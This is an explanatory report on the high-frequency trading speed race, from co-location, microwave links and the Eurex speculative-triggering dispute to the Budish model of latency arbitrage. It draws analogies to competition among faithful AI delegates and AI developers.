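# The high-frequency trading speed race as a model of AI arms races

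## How trading firms came to compete on speed

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading by firms whose profits depend on reacting to events within milliseconds or less. The Congressional Research Service called HFT a broad term with no precise legal meaning in *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a briefing for the US Congress. By 2019, HFT accounted for about half of all buying and selling on many of the world's most important markets, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *Just how fast?* (2019).

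As late as the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades. Computers then took over in nearly every kind of asset, and trading became cheaper, mostly in the early years of the change (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*). The machines also kept getting faster. Latency is the delay between an event and the arrival of a trader's response at the exchange. Traders commonly measured it in milliseconds around 2010, and in microseconds (millionths of a second) or even nanoseconds (billionths) a decade later. MacKenzie regularly asked how long the fastest systems took to respond to a price signal with an order. In 2011 the answer was five microseconds. By 2018 it was 84 nanoseconds, according to data from the European futures exchange Eurex, and light travels only about 25 metres in that time.

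A company's worth does not change in 84 nanoseconds. In his talk *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023), one of the economists who have studied the race most closely, points out that a company reports its earnings roughly once every eight billion milliseconds, after the market has closed. Most of the value of a tiny head start comes instead from the way exchanges match buyers with sellers.

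### The order book and the spread

Most exchanges run a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The exchange matches these offers by best price, then by earliest arrival. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $100.00, and the book holds only an offer to buy 100 shares at $99.99 and an offer to sell 100 shares at $100.01. An investor who wants to trade immediately pays $100.01 to buy or gets $99.99 to sell. An investor willing to wait can post a new offer. A new offer to sell at $100.00 would go ahead of the existing one because its price is lower, while a new offer to sell at $100.01 would go behind it because it arrived later.

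Suppose one trader posted both of the original offers. A trader who posts standing offers for others to accept is called a liquidity provider, or market maker. The provider earns money from the two-cent gap between the offers, which is called the bid-ask spread. If the provider buys a share from a hurried seller at $99.99 and sells it to a hurried buyer at $100.01, it keeps two cents, or one cent per trade. Investors bear that cost, and in return they don't have to wait for one another.

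The pay has to cover the risk that the price falls while the provider is holding shares, and the risk that the other trader knows something about the company that the provider does not. According to *The New Stock Market* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2015), HFT firms do most of this work in American shares, where they post the majority of quotes. Fast firms are therefore on both sides of the race, and the same firm can be the provider in one race and try to pick off somebody else's offer in the next.

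### One race from start to finish

A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a set later date at a price agreed now. The best-known share-index future in the United States follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It trades at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whose computers are in the city's outer suburbs. Funds that hold the same companies' shares are traded in data centres in northern New Jersey, more than a thousand kilometres to the east. MacKenzie reports that trading is so concentrated in futures that their prices often move a fraction of a second before share prices do.

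Suppose a burst of buying in Chicago then pushes the future up by the equivalent of ten cents on the fund. The news travels to New Jersey over links that firms have built for this purpose, and several firms receive it at almost the same moment. The fund's shares are now worth $100.10, but the offer to sell them at $100.01 is still in the book. That offer is now a stale quote, which means its price no longer reflects public news.

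The provider sends a message to cancel it. Other firms, at the same time, send orders to buy at $100.01. This is sniping: trading against a stale quote before its owner can cancel it. If the cancellation gets to the front of the exchange's queue first, the provider escapes and every sniper receives a notice of failure. If a sniper's order gets there first, the sniper pays $100.01 for shares worth $100.10, and the provider learns that its cancellation came too late. The loss is nine cents a share. Since the provider earns one cent a share on an ordinary trade, it needs nine ordinary trades of the same size to make up for one sniping. (A rise of half a cent would have started no race, because buying at $100.01 would still have been a bad deal.)

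The provider is also outnumbered. If ten equally fast firms are watching, the provider tries to cancel its quote while the other nine try to snipe it, so the provider can expect to lose nine times out of ten. Budish gives the chance of losing as (N − 1)/N for N firms.

Chicago and New Jersey are the textbook pair, but Aquilina and colleagues list many other examples, including government bonds of slightly different maturities, options and their underlying shares, and sets of three currencies whose exchange rates have to agree. The simplest case is a single share that trades in several places. In 2021 the United States had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues, so a large enough price change on one could start a race on all the rest. For a long time nobody could count these races, because ordinary market data leave out failed messages and show only the winner's trade, which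 looks like any other.

### Why somebody has to be first

Exchanges usually run continuous trading, which means they process messages one at a time in order of arrival. Even if ten messages about the same quote arrive together, the exchange's computer has to process one of them first, and its sender gets the whole benefit.

Before computers, trading floors also gave priority to the best price and then to whoever came first, but a difference of a millionth of a second did not matter when people did the trading. Computers apply the rule even to differences that small. Aquilina and colleagues observe that even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and ran identical equipment, one of them would still collect the profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, therefore blame the market's design rather than the firms' conduct. They propose that exchanges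 hold frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval (a tenth of a second, for example) and clear them together at one price.

When profit depends on whose order arrives first, trading firms lose money if their computers are far from the exchange's. Exchanges therefore rent out space for traders' computers inside their data centres, a service called co-location. *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2019), published by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the exchange NYSE Chicago's plan to offer co-location at a data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, and to charge customers by the cabinet and by the kilowatt. Nasdaq's *Co-Location (CoLo)* describes the same kind of service, open to all customers, and advertises connections that cut the round trip by two to five microseconds on average. Once all the serious competitors have rented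 space, co-location no longer puts any of them ahead, but a firm that moved out would fall behind.

### Private information and public news

Traders have long made money by knowing more than other people. Someone who spends a month studying a drug company's trials and buys its shares before others understand the results profits from private information. The profit rewards the research, and the buying moves the price closer to what the company is worth. In the standard economic models of this, which date from 1985, the liquidity provider loses money to better-informed traders and sets a spread wide enough to cover the loss.

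In the Chicago example, no firm has done any research, and every firm in the race sees the same price move and understands it equally well. Economic theory long held that nobody could profit from such news, because competing traders would move the price to its new level at once. Budish says such information "is supposed to get into prices for free." Under continuous trading, however, whoever acts first on the public information makes a profit, which is called latency arbitrage.

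The two kinds of profit are a little harder to separate than this suggests. When the Chicago price has reached one firm but not its rival, the faster firm briefly knows something the rival doesn't. But this head start involves no insight, because the slower firm is about to receive the same price and draw the same conclusion. The faster firm brings the fund's price into line perhaps a few microseconds sooner than would have happened anyway, and it is hard to think of an investor who would make a better decision as a result.

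Investors pay for sniping because a provider who expects to lose to snipers charges a wider spread. The formal model makes this connection exact. For a long time, people made claims about how much investors pay without measuring it. The journalist Michael Lewis wrote in *Flash Boys* (2014) that the market was "rigged", and in 2016 Bill Harts, the head of an HFT lobby group, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues quote both men, then estimate that latency arbitrage is worth on the order of $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

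### What makes it an arms race

In this report, an arms race is a contest in which each side's spending is rational given the others' spending, but much of that spending cancels out. Suppose two equally fast trading firms split a prize of $100 million a year, so each makes $50 million. A faster link costs $20 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and clears $80 million, while its rival makes nothing. The rival then does better to buy the link too and clear $30 million. The firms again split the prize equally, but each is $20 million a year worse off than before. Neither gains by giving up the link alone, because it would save $20 million but lose $50 million.

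Competition often does some good even when no firm gains an advantage. If two bakeries buy equally good new ovens, neither gains on the other, but the town gets better bread. The value of a race depends on how much others benefit once the rivals have matched each other's spending, and in the speed race that benefit may not be zero. A liquidity provider who can cancel quotes sooner is less exposed to snipers and might offer investors a narrower spread, but only evidence from real markets can show how often that happens.

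### Why the case bears on AI

Trading algorithms mostly do what their owners want, whereas much of the worry about artificial intelligence concerns machines that do not. A firm that owns a sniping program wants it to trade against stale quotes, and the firm that posted a stale quote wants its own program to cancel it in time. Programming errors happen, but the race does not depend on them. Any waste comes from competition between programs that work as intended.

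Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, draw this distinction formally. They study principals (the people, firms or states for whom agents act) who hand their decisions to machines. Control fails when a machine does not act on its principal's wishes, and cooperation fails when the machines work badly together. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coastal road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and slow each other down, although the two together would do better if one took the coastal road. The paper also proves more generally that, even when each principal controls its agent perfectly, the only stable outcome of a game can leave the principals worse off than they could have been, by an arbitrarily large margin.

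*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI in general: aligning each system with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. It defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among parties with partly overlapping interests that could be improved for someone without hurting anyone else. Two trading firms that have each spent $20 million to keep up with each other fit that definition, even if neither is hostile and nothing malfunctions.

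One comparison between the speed race and AI concerns AI delegates, systems that each act for one principal and faithfully pursue that principal's aims, such as an assistant that books travel or haggles over a price. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. They expect pressure for such bargaining to run at ever higher frequency, and they call the result "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading. Their main warning from finance is about the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading played a part. Waste is a separate problem, which would build up even without a crash.

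The other comparison is with the companies that build AI. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, describes firms spending ever more on computing power for ever smaller improvements, partly because many people in the industry believe that the winner will take all and that even a slightly better model will bring outsized rewards. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion for data centres worldwide between 2025 and 2028. The speed race also offered large rewards for a small lead. But here companies are competing to build the machines, which may not do what their owners want. A better model may also be worth having even after every rival has one just as good.

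## What firms built to save time

Distance began to matter to automated traders once an exchange could match orders faster than a message could cross the country. Island, an electronic venue for technology shares, reached that point in the late 1990s. MacKenzie told its story on the podcast Odd Lots (2026). Island matched a buyer with a seller in two milliseconds, while an earlier electronic system took a couple of seconds. Tradebot, one of the firms trading on Island, kept its computers in Kansas City. A signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to travel through glass fibre from Kansas City to New York and back, so Tradebot's orders spent far more time in transit than in the exchange. Firms in that position moved their machines into Island's computer room or, if they couldn't get in, into somebody else's office in the same building.

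### From Chicago to New Jersey

A computer next door to one exchange still has to wait for news from another. The most valuable news came from the futures exchange in Chicago. Around 2005 it travelled to New Jersey on ordinary fibre-optic cables, and neither the exchanges nor the trading firms controlled the exact route. A trading firm called Getco then joined the shortest stretches of existing cable into a route that people in the business called the gold line. In 2010 a new company, Spread Networks, laid its own cable, drilling under car parks to stay close to the geodesic, the shortest path between two points on the earth's surface. Budish and colleagues put the cost at about $300 million. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

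It did not stay the fastest link for long. In the same year, the computer scientist Alex Pilosov led construction of the first microwave link for trading on this route, according to Conversable Economist's *The Physicality of Technology* (2024). A microwave link passes a radio signal along a chain of dishes on towers, each in sight of the next. By 2015, the fastest microwave round trip had fallen to about 8.1 milliseconds.

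Microwave links are faster than fibre because light slows down in glass. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond in a vacuum, but only about 200 in the glass core of a fibre. Air slows a radio signal by roughly 0.03 per cent. Today's data centres are about 1,180 kilometres apart in a straight line, so even a perfectly straight glass fibre would need 11.8 milliseconds for the round trip, too long to have kept Spread ahead of microwave.

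The towers have to stand in particular places, and the people who own those places can charge for them. Conversable Economist describes these payments as rent in the economist's sense, meaning income from controlling something scarce. When a trading firm pays a landowner far more than a mast is worth, the payment transfers money but uses up little labour or material. The $300 million Spread spent on its cable, by contrast, went on digging and glass, and that labour and material could not then be used for anything else.

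### How much is left to gain

Light in a vacuum takes 3.94 milliseconds to travel 1,180 kilometres, or 7.87 milliseconds for the round trip, and no signal can cover the distance in less time.

| Link | Round trip (milliseconds) | Above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Best fibre before Spread | 16 | 8.1 |
| Spread's cable, 2010 | 13 | 5.1 |
| A perfectly straight glass fibre (hypothetical) | 11.8 | 3.9 |
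| Microwave, about 2015 | 8.1 | 0.2 |
| Light in a vacuum | 7.87 | 0 |

The two oldest figures are for a slightly shorter trip, because the futures exchange's computers were then in downtown Chicago, about 50 kilometres closer to New Jersey. Even so, within about five years firms had achieved roughly 97 per cent of the time savings that were physically possible. Bytepawn's *Better be first 99% of the time than second 100%*, a post on a personal blog, gives a later one-way time of 3.98 milliseconds, which would leave less than a tenth of a millisecond to save on the round trip.

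To a trading firm, however, a tenth of a millisecond is a long time. A route 300 metres shorter than a rival's delivers the news one microsecond earlier, which is enough to win the race every time. Firms could therefore keep competing over this route long after they had made nearly all the possible progress on it.

### Rain, oceans and other obstacles

Rain weakens microwaves, especially at higher frequencies. Many firms still moved to higher frequencies, up to 23 gigahertz. Their reasoning, given in the title of Bytepawn's post, was that a link that is fastest on dry days earns more than a slower one that never fails. They also kept fibre, so news still arrives during a storm, a few milliseconds late. Economists later used these storms as a natural experiment. Lake Michigan was also in the way of the towers, so engineers sent the signal 80 kilometres across the water from the tops of skyscrapers.

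Within New Jersey, links between data centres are short but have to carry more data, so firms use millimetre waves, which have higher frequencies still. Rain badly disrupts millimetre waves and fog is the main problem for lasers, so one supplier combined the two in a single link. *Be grateful for drizzle*, MacKenzie's September 2014 essay in the London Review of Books, reported that infrared lasers were already carrying stock-market data over New Jersey and might soon do so over London.

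Firms can't build towers across oceans, but shortwave radio can cross them because the signal bounces off the upper atmosphere, although it carries very little data. Its use is still partly experimental. *The need for speed*, a 2025 feature in the trade magazine Global Trading, mentions a lawsuit in which Skywave Networks accuses two leading trading firms, Virtu and Jump, of fraud in their use of experimental shortwave licences. Both firms dispute the accusation.

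Over land, satellite links are slower than microwave. A round trip between Chicago and New Jersey through a satellite 550 kilometres up, a common height for internet satellites, takes at least 10.8 milliseconds, which is faster than fibre-optic cable but slower than microwave. Satellites are more promising over oceans, where their main rival is fibre-optic cable on the seabed, but satellite links for trading are still an idea rather than an established service.

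Hollow-core fibre is a better fit for firms' existing networks. Light travels through air or gas inside the glass, so the signal is nearly as fast as microwave, and rain doesn't disrupt it. Burying a thousand kilometres of it would repeat the expense of Spread's cable, so it suits short runs, such as the last stretch from a tower to a data centre. Manufacturers sell it, but trading firms don't publish how much they use.

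### Inside the data centre

Once the news reaches the right building, it still has to get to a firm's computer, and the firm's order has to get to the exchange's computer. MacKenzie told Odd Lots that this last stretch was a kind of Wild West for a while, with stories of traders drilling holes in walls to shorten their cables. All the major exchanges now require every customer's cable to be the same length, so if a firm's machines are close to the exchange's, the spare fibre is coiled up.

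Deutsche Börse, the German company that owns the futures exchange Eurex, applies this rule very strictly. *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), its technical presentation for customers, guarantees that no two cables to the exchange differ by more than 35 centimetres, or 1.75 nanoseconds of travel time. The old tolerance was half a metre, and the company plans to tighten the new one. If two messages reach the same network switch more than three nanoseconds apart, the later one never overtakes the earlier one, so a one-metre difference in cable length could decide a race.

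Once their cables were equal, firms worked on other ways to be faster, most importantly specialised chips. An ordinary computer copies an incoming message into memory, runs a program on it and sends out the result. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, measured production software that took a median of about one microsecond to read a price message and update its copy of the order book. A rival with a specialised chip could have read the price, decided and replied many times over in that time.

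The usual chip for this purpose is a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA. The buyer can configure its circuits to do one fixed job, such as comparing a futures price with a threshold and sending an order, without running a program. PERC's *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a review of MacKenzie's book of that name, describes how traders' attention shifted from where their machines were located to chips like these. According to an essay in the online magazine Berfrois, FPGAs are faster than ordinary computers but much less flexible, and the few people who can program them well are expensive.

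FPGAs respond in tens of nanoseconds. David Taylor, who runs the equipment supplier Exegy, told Global Trading that firms trying to reach ten nanoseconds now design their own chips, with improvements even in the step that converts light from the fibre into an electrical signal. Stephane Tyc of McKay Brothers, which sells network links, said that an FPGA might save nanoseconds, while better transport could save milliseconds. Each man was describing what his company sells, and Tyc's comparison applies better to new firms than to the leaders, who already have the best links and have only nanoseconds left to save.

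According to Deutsche Börse, at least 2,787 nanoseconds must pass on its network between when a market-data message leaves and when an order responding to it arrives. In the most active products, about ten of the leading firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds. Their own equipment therefore accounts for at most 43 nanoseconds of the total, and their times differ by no more than that.

### Three nanoseconds at Eurex

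With so many firms that close together, some began to compete over the first few bytes of a message. The dispute that followed at Eurex is the best-documented episode of the race in recent years, largely because one firm went to court.

Prices reach a trader in packets, whose bits arrive one after another. As Deutsche Börse explains, the first bits show only that a packet is coming. The next ones identify its stream and the type of message, and the price and quantity come up to 100 nanoseconds after the start. A firm that waits for the price before acting will lose. The fastest firms use speculative triggering, which means they start sending an order as soon as the first bits arrive and keep reading while they send. This works because the exchange's switches start forwarding a packet before they have received all of it, so the opening bytes of an order already hold its place in the queue.

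Often the news turns out to be unimportant, and the firm no longer wants the order it has started to send. Firms used to send these orders anyway, and the useless traffic burdened Eurex's trading system. In July 2020 Eurex set up a network address that discards whatever it receives. It also uses markers near the start of each market-data packet to show whether the news is likely to matter. A firm that no longer wants its order can redirect it to the discard address while the rest of the order is still leaving the machine. The number of messages reaching the trading system fell considerably.

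The disputed technique starts even earlier, before any news arrives. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports the account of Mosaic Finance, the Paris trading firm that complained about it. According to Mosaic, a firm sends a constant stream of packet openings with no data after them. When news arrives, the firm attaches an order to an opening that is already on its way. The opening of a packet is eight bytes long and takes 6.4 nanoseconds to send on Eurex's lines. Mosaic's laboratory tests showed a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds, while its complaint put the advantage at 3.2 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about a metre.

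Eurex limited each line to 30,000 frames (properly formed packets) a second. Mosaic alleged that some rivals were sending millions of malformed fragments a second over three lines, and that Eurex's monitoring equipment did not count them. Mosaic called the practice "corrupt speculative triggering", while Eurex calls it "advanced speculative triggering" and says it is allowed.

Mosaic's main evidence was its own trial. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports that Mosaic used the technique in ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. Mosaic was first into the order book for DAX futures, which follow the main German share index, in 28 per cent of attempts, up from 7 per cent. The trial was short and Mosaic had an interest in the result, but the result is plausible because among ten nearly equal firms, a lead of three nanoseconds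 could move one from the middle to the front.

Mosaic's estimates of the money involved are harder to accept. Extrapolating from the trial to all its strategies, it concluded that it was missing €75 million of revenue a year. It has also said the advantage could have cost market participants up to €100 million. But a firm wins 28 per cent of the time only while most of its rivals lack the technique. If they had all adopted it, Mosaic's share would have fallen back towards 7 per cent, and every firm would have been paying for extra lines. Most of the disputed money would also have gone from one trading firm to another.

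Eurex rejected the complaint. It said its monitoring had found no abuse, and that the bytes before a frame do not count towards the limit because they are not a frame. Vincent Akkermans, a former developer at the trading firm Optiver, told Global Trading he would be surprised if an exchange failed to notice large amounts of invalid traffic. He said his colleagues had known they could spoil a message at the last moment but regarded it as against the rules. He left Optiver in 2018, so his account doesn't cover the period in dispute.

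No authority has publicly ruled on who was right. Mosaic asked a court in Wiesbaden to order the exchange supervisor of the state of Hesse to intervene. The court refused in December 2024 because the supervisor acts for the public, not for individual firms. The court did not consider whether the allegations were true. In February 2025 Mosaic took its complaint to the European Union's securities regulator.

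On 8 December 2025 Eurex announced a rule change in a circular to its customers. Eurex (2025) acknowledged that it allows firms to send custom signal patterns to reduce latency, provided they do not disturb its systems or break its rules, and that it had not yet set a limit on such patterns. That supports Mosaic's claim that the existing limit did not cover the fragments. It also supports Eurex, because firms could not have exceeded a limit that did not apply to the fragments. From 20 April 2026, Eurex would count every packet that a firm starts, finished or not. The ceilings would stay at 30,000 a second and 600,000 a minute.

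Traders told Global Trading that this amounted to a ban, which a Eurex spokesman denied. The traders' view is more plausible if Mosaic's description of the technique is accurate, because a firm that started one fragment every microsecond would use up a second's allowance in 30 milliseconds. Firms can still send fragments, but not in a constant stream. The traders added that reaction times after 20 April would show whether the practice had stopped.

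Global Trading reported in January 2026 that the New York Stock Exchange had taken a tougher line than Eurex, and in February that the Hong Kong exchange and Cboe, an American exchange company, had also clarified that they ban the practice. Cboe proposed a rule to spell out conduct that it already considers disruptive and illegal (SEC, 2026). Two industry groups objected, one of them the Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money. According to *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback*, by the law firm Katten, they found the wording vague and feared that it would catch honest trading. Cboe replied that messages sent to reduce latency rather than to trade are prohibited. The SEC suspended the rule in March and later gave itself until 30 September 2026 to approve or reject it.

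The trading firms' own association resisted this ban on useless messages, even though such a ban would save every firm money. Its stated objections were to how the rule was drafted, and a firm can want its rivals restrained and still fear a rule that might be used against itself.

### Why firms keep going

The core of the arms race, MacKenzie told Odd Lots, is that the firms on both sides of a stale quote are usually HFT firms. Neither can decide it is fast enough, because that depends on how fast the other is. He does not expect the race to end, because firms can always get closer to zero delay without reaching it. He can imagine them competing over picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Deutsche Börse already measures its switches in steps of 15 picoseconds.

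A firm that sends a fragment before the news arrives, then builds an order on it, can have a reaction time below zero. According to Mosaic, such an order carries a timestamp a few nanoseconds earlier than the news it responds to.

MacKenzie thinks the limit on firms is financial. They have to recover what they spend on speed from their trading profits, and he estimates the profits available from this kind of trading at perhaps a few billion dollars a year. Spending $50 billion on faster technology would therefore be foolish. He thinks this is why trading is still getting faster, but no longer at an accelerating rate.

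The published reaction times fit his description. Between 2011 and 2018 the fastest response time fell about sixtyfold, to 84 nanoseconds. In 2025 Taylor told Global Trading that a few leading firms had reached nine nanoseconds, only about a ninefold improvement in seven years. These figures come from different people who may not have measured quite the same thing. They also don't prove that cost caused the slowdown, because progress would slow even with unlimited money as engineers ran out of nanoseconds to remove.

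Spending across the industry can hold up even when the leaders slow down. Taylor described the group at the very top as small and stable, with the fiercest competition just below it. Global Trading analysed 2.3 billion orders in DAX futures and found that the share modified within a millisecond rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to over 17 per cent in 2024, which fits Taylor's account. Suppliers now sell equipment that only the leaders used to have, so more firms can compete on speed.

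The expense has also changed what sort of firm can compete. In the early days, MacKenzie says, a trader at a small firm could buy a faster server with a personal credit card and have it running in the data centre in a week or ten days. Six months would have been fast for a bank. This was part of the reason small firms run by their founders beat the banks. A new firm could start with about ten people then, but it would need much more money today. In an interview published by GARP, an association of risk managers, one person remarked that some HFT firms might be happy to see batch auctions because the arms race costs them so much. If that is right, those firms keep spending on a race they would rather see stopped, but the remark is one person's impression and the interview doesn't name the firms.

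How much HFT firms spend on speed is mostly unknown. They usually trade their owners' money, so most don't have to explain their costs to outside investors. MacKenzie was willing to name Getco as the builder of the gold line only because the firm is no longer directly in business. Maciejewski notes that even the software practices Chicago trading firms developed during the arms race are known only second-hand, from people's recollections. People who talk publicly about money and speed are often selling equipment or trying to win a lawsuit.

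The price of Spread's cable is one of the few costs known publicly, and it covers a single link that lost its lead within a few years. Nobody outside the firms can add up what they spent on towers, chips, salaries and rented lines, or say how much of that equipment a market maker would have bought anyway to quote good prices. MacKenzie's reasoning implies an upper limit, since firms can't keep spending more on speed than it earns them. Competition might push actual spending close to that limit or leave it far below.

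## The theory that the race wastes what it spends

In Budish and colleagues' model, competition pushes trading firms to spend exactly as much on speed as speed earns them, and investors pay the whole amount. The algebra is short, and economists have since disagreed mostly about the assumptions.

### A market without secrets

The model contains one security and one public signal, which stands for something like the futures price in Chicago. The security's value always equals the signal. The signal usually stays constant but occasionally jumps up or down at unpredictable times. Investors arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one share immediately, and they have no private information. Trading firms are always present, watching the signal and trying to buy below it and sell above it.

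Budish describes these assumptions as purposefully strong. They remove both of the usual reasons for a spread, because nobody in the model has private information and a firm can always sell a share at its true value at no cost. Sniping is the only reason a spread remains. Without it, competition would bring the spread to zero, with firms offering unlimited shares at the signal price.

Suppose N firms are equally fast. One is the liquidity provider, which offers to trade one share on each side of the signal, and the other N − 1 are snipers. When the signal jumps, the exchange receives all N messages at once and processes them in random order, so one of the snipers gets the share with probability (N − 1)/N. With two firms the provider loses half the races, and with five it loses four out of five.

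### What sets the spread

Let A be the number of investors who arrive each minute, K the number of jumps each minute, J the size of a jump, and h half the spread, which is what an investor pays on one trade. A jump smaller than h starts no race. A larger one is worth J − h to whoever wins. The prize per minute, V, is therefore

V = K × Pr(J > h) × E(J − h | J > h)

where Pr(J > h) is the share of jumps larger than h and E(J − h | J > h) is the average profit on those jumps.

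The provider collects A × h from investors and loses V × (N − 1)/N to snipers. Each sniper makes V/N. Since any firm can take either role, both roles have to pay the same:

A × h − V × (N − 1)/N = V/N

Moving the provider's losses to the right-hand side gives the condition that fixes the spread:

A × h = V

If the spread were wider than this, a sniper would earn more by undercutting the provider, and if it were narrower, the provider would earn more by withdrawing its quotes and sniping somebody else's. Widening the spread raises what investors pay and lowers what snipers can win, so only one spread satisfies the condition.

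The spread doesn't depend on the number of firms. It has to cover the provider's losses to snipers plus the profit the provider could have made as a sniper. With more snipers, the provider loses more often, but each sniper wins less often, so the forgone profit falls by as much as the losses rise, and the two always add up to V.

Suppose 50 investors and 10 jumps arrive each minute, and every jump is 3 cents. The condition becomes 50h = 10 × (3 − h), so h is half a cent and the spread is 1 cent. Investors pay 50 × 0.5 = 25 cents a minute. Each jump is worth 2.5 cents to the winner, so the prize is also 25 cents a minute. With five firms, the provider takes 25 cents from investors, loses eight of the ten races at 2.5 cents each, and keeps 5 cents. Each of the four snipers wins two races and also makes 5 cents.

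Investors who want more than one share pay even more. Suppose ten of the 50 want two shares. A provider who offers a second share alongside the first can sell it only to those ten, but snipers will take both shares after every jump. The condition for the second share is 10h = 10 × (3 − h), which gives a spread of 3 cents instead of 1. Sniping therefore makes markets thin as well as costly, because snipers always want everything on offer, while most investors want less.

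### Where the money goes

So far the firms have had their speed for free. Now suppose that being fast costs each firm c cents a minute, and that a slow firm never beats a fast one. A fast firm makes V/N before paying for its equipment, whichever role it takes. If V/N is more than c, another firm can enter and make money. Firms keep entering until nothing is left over, at which point N × c = V. Together with the condition for the spread, this gives

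N × c = V = A × h

Total spending on speed equals the prize, and both equal what investors pay. In the example, if speed costs each firm 5 cents a minute, five firms enter and together spend the entire 25 cents. A sixth firm stays out because its entry would cut each firm's earnings to about 4.2 cents, less than the 5 cents that speed costs.

If the cost of speed halves to 2.5 cents, ten firms enter and again spend a total of 25 cents. The spread is still 1 cent. The provider now loses nine races in ten instead of eight in ten, but it makes up for this because sniping has become less profitable too. In most industries, cheaper machinery eventually lowers prices for customers, but here it only brings more firms into the race. Suppliers now sell equipment that only the leading trading firms used to have, and in the model this would not change what investors pay.

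### A truce would help only the firms

Suppose the five firms agree to give up their fast equipment. Price jumps still make quotes stale, and the exchange still has to put the messages from five equally slow firms in some order. Each firm still makes 5 cents a minute but no longer spends it on fast equipment, so together they are 25 cents a minute better off.

But any firm that breaks the agreement will win every race. It would take the whole 25 cents and pay 5 for its equipment. The table shows what one firm makes, in cents a minute, depending on how many of the other four buy speed.

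| Other firms that buy speed | Profit from buying it too | Profit from staying slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Buying speed is never the worse choice, and it is better unless all four rivals have already bought it. So all five buy it and make nothing, although they could have made 5 cents each. Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

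Investors pay 25 cents a minute whether the firms race or keep the truce. The spread depends on how often investors arrive and on how often and how far the signal jumps, and a truce changes none of these. A slow provider facing slow snipers loses as often as a fast provider facing fast ones, so it charges the same spread.

In the model, trading would cost the same if the firms slowed down, but the firms would keep the money they now pay for cables and chips. Short summaries of the model tend to make this unclear. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, presents the race as a game between two firms. If neither invests in speed, both keep their profits. If both invest, their profits are "competed back to the spread paid by investors". A reader could easily conclude that trading would be cheaper if the firms slowed down.

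A truce would still benefit society by freeing engineers and materials for other uses. But a rule that only caps spending on speed would work like an enforced truce, and trading firms would keep the money saved. To lower what investors pay, an exchange has to reduce the reward for being first, as Budish and colleagues intend their batch auctions to do.

### Faster machines, same prize

The formula for V does not include the firms' speeds. If every firm's reaction time fell from a millisecond to a microsecond, the signal would jump just as often and each jump would be worth just as much to the winner. Budish and colleagues conclude that the race never ends by itself, because getting faster does not reduce the reward for being faster. Their price data from 2005 to 2011 fit this conclusion.

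A draft of *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican 2014) opens with an old joke from the trade press. Two high-frequency traders meet a hungry lion, and one puts on running shoes. He can't outrun the lion, but he only has to outrun his colleague. If both had put on running shoes, the lion would still have caught one of them.

The exact claim is narrower than "speed makes no difference". The following table applies three changes to the example.

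| Change | Spread (cents) | Prize per minute (cents) | Firms | Spending per minute (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Every firm becomes a thousand times faster at the same cost | 1 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Speed costs half as much | 1 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Jumps are 6 cents instead of 3 | 2 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

Speed determines which firm wins, so a firm that gets ahead of the rest takes the whole prize until they catch up. Speed also determines how soon prices adjust, because a stale quote lasts only until the first message reaches it.

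Quicker adjustment hardly affects investors at these speeds. Suppose quotes stay stale for a millisecond after each jump. If 50 investors arrive and 10 jumps occur each minute, an investor will meet a stale quote about once every two hours. Half of those investors will want the side of the market that isn't stale, and the rest will get a bargain at the provider's expense. Cutting the millisecond to a microsecond makes these encounters a thousand times rarer, but they were already too rare to have much effect on anybody's costs.

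The prize grows when prices jump more often or by larger amounts, so firms should earn most from speed in turbulent periods. Budish and colleagues take these jumps as given, and Kuhle (2022) objects to this in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*. In his model, the price gaps come from investors who split a large order between two exchanges. A fast trader sees the part that arrives first and buys on the other exchange before the second part gets there.

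Kuhle considers an investor in Albany, New York, whose orders take an average of 51 milliseconds to reach New York City and 103 to reach Chicago, with a lot of variation. A fast trader's signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities. If the investor sends both orders at once, in about 96 per cent of such trades the fast trader can see the first order arrive and reach the other exchange before the second does. Kuhle proposes letting investors attach an execution time to each order. If both exchanges held the orders until 150 milliseconds after the investor sent them, more than 99 per cent would execute together and the fast trader would lose this opportunity.

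If he is right, investors could shrink part of the prize just by timing their orders better. The 96 per cent is probably too high for the trades that matter most, because his delays are those of ordinary internet connections, and the institutions that can move an index future usually have better ones. Timing orders also wouldn't help when the jump comes from real news, such as an interest-rate decision, that makes everybody's quotes stale at once.

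### When spending falls short of the prize

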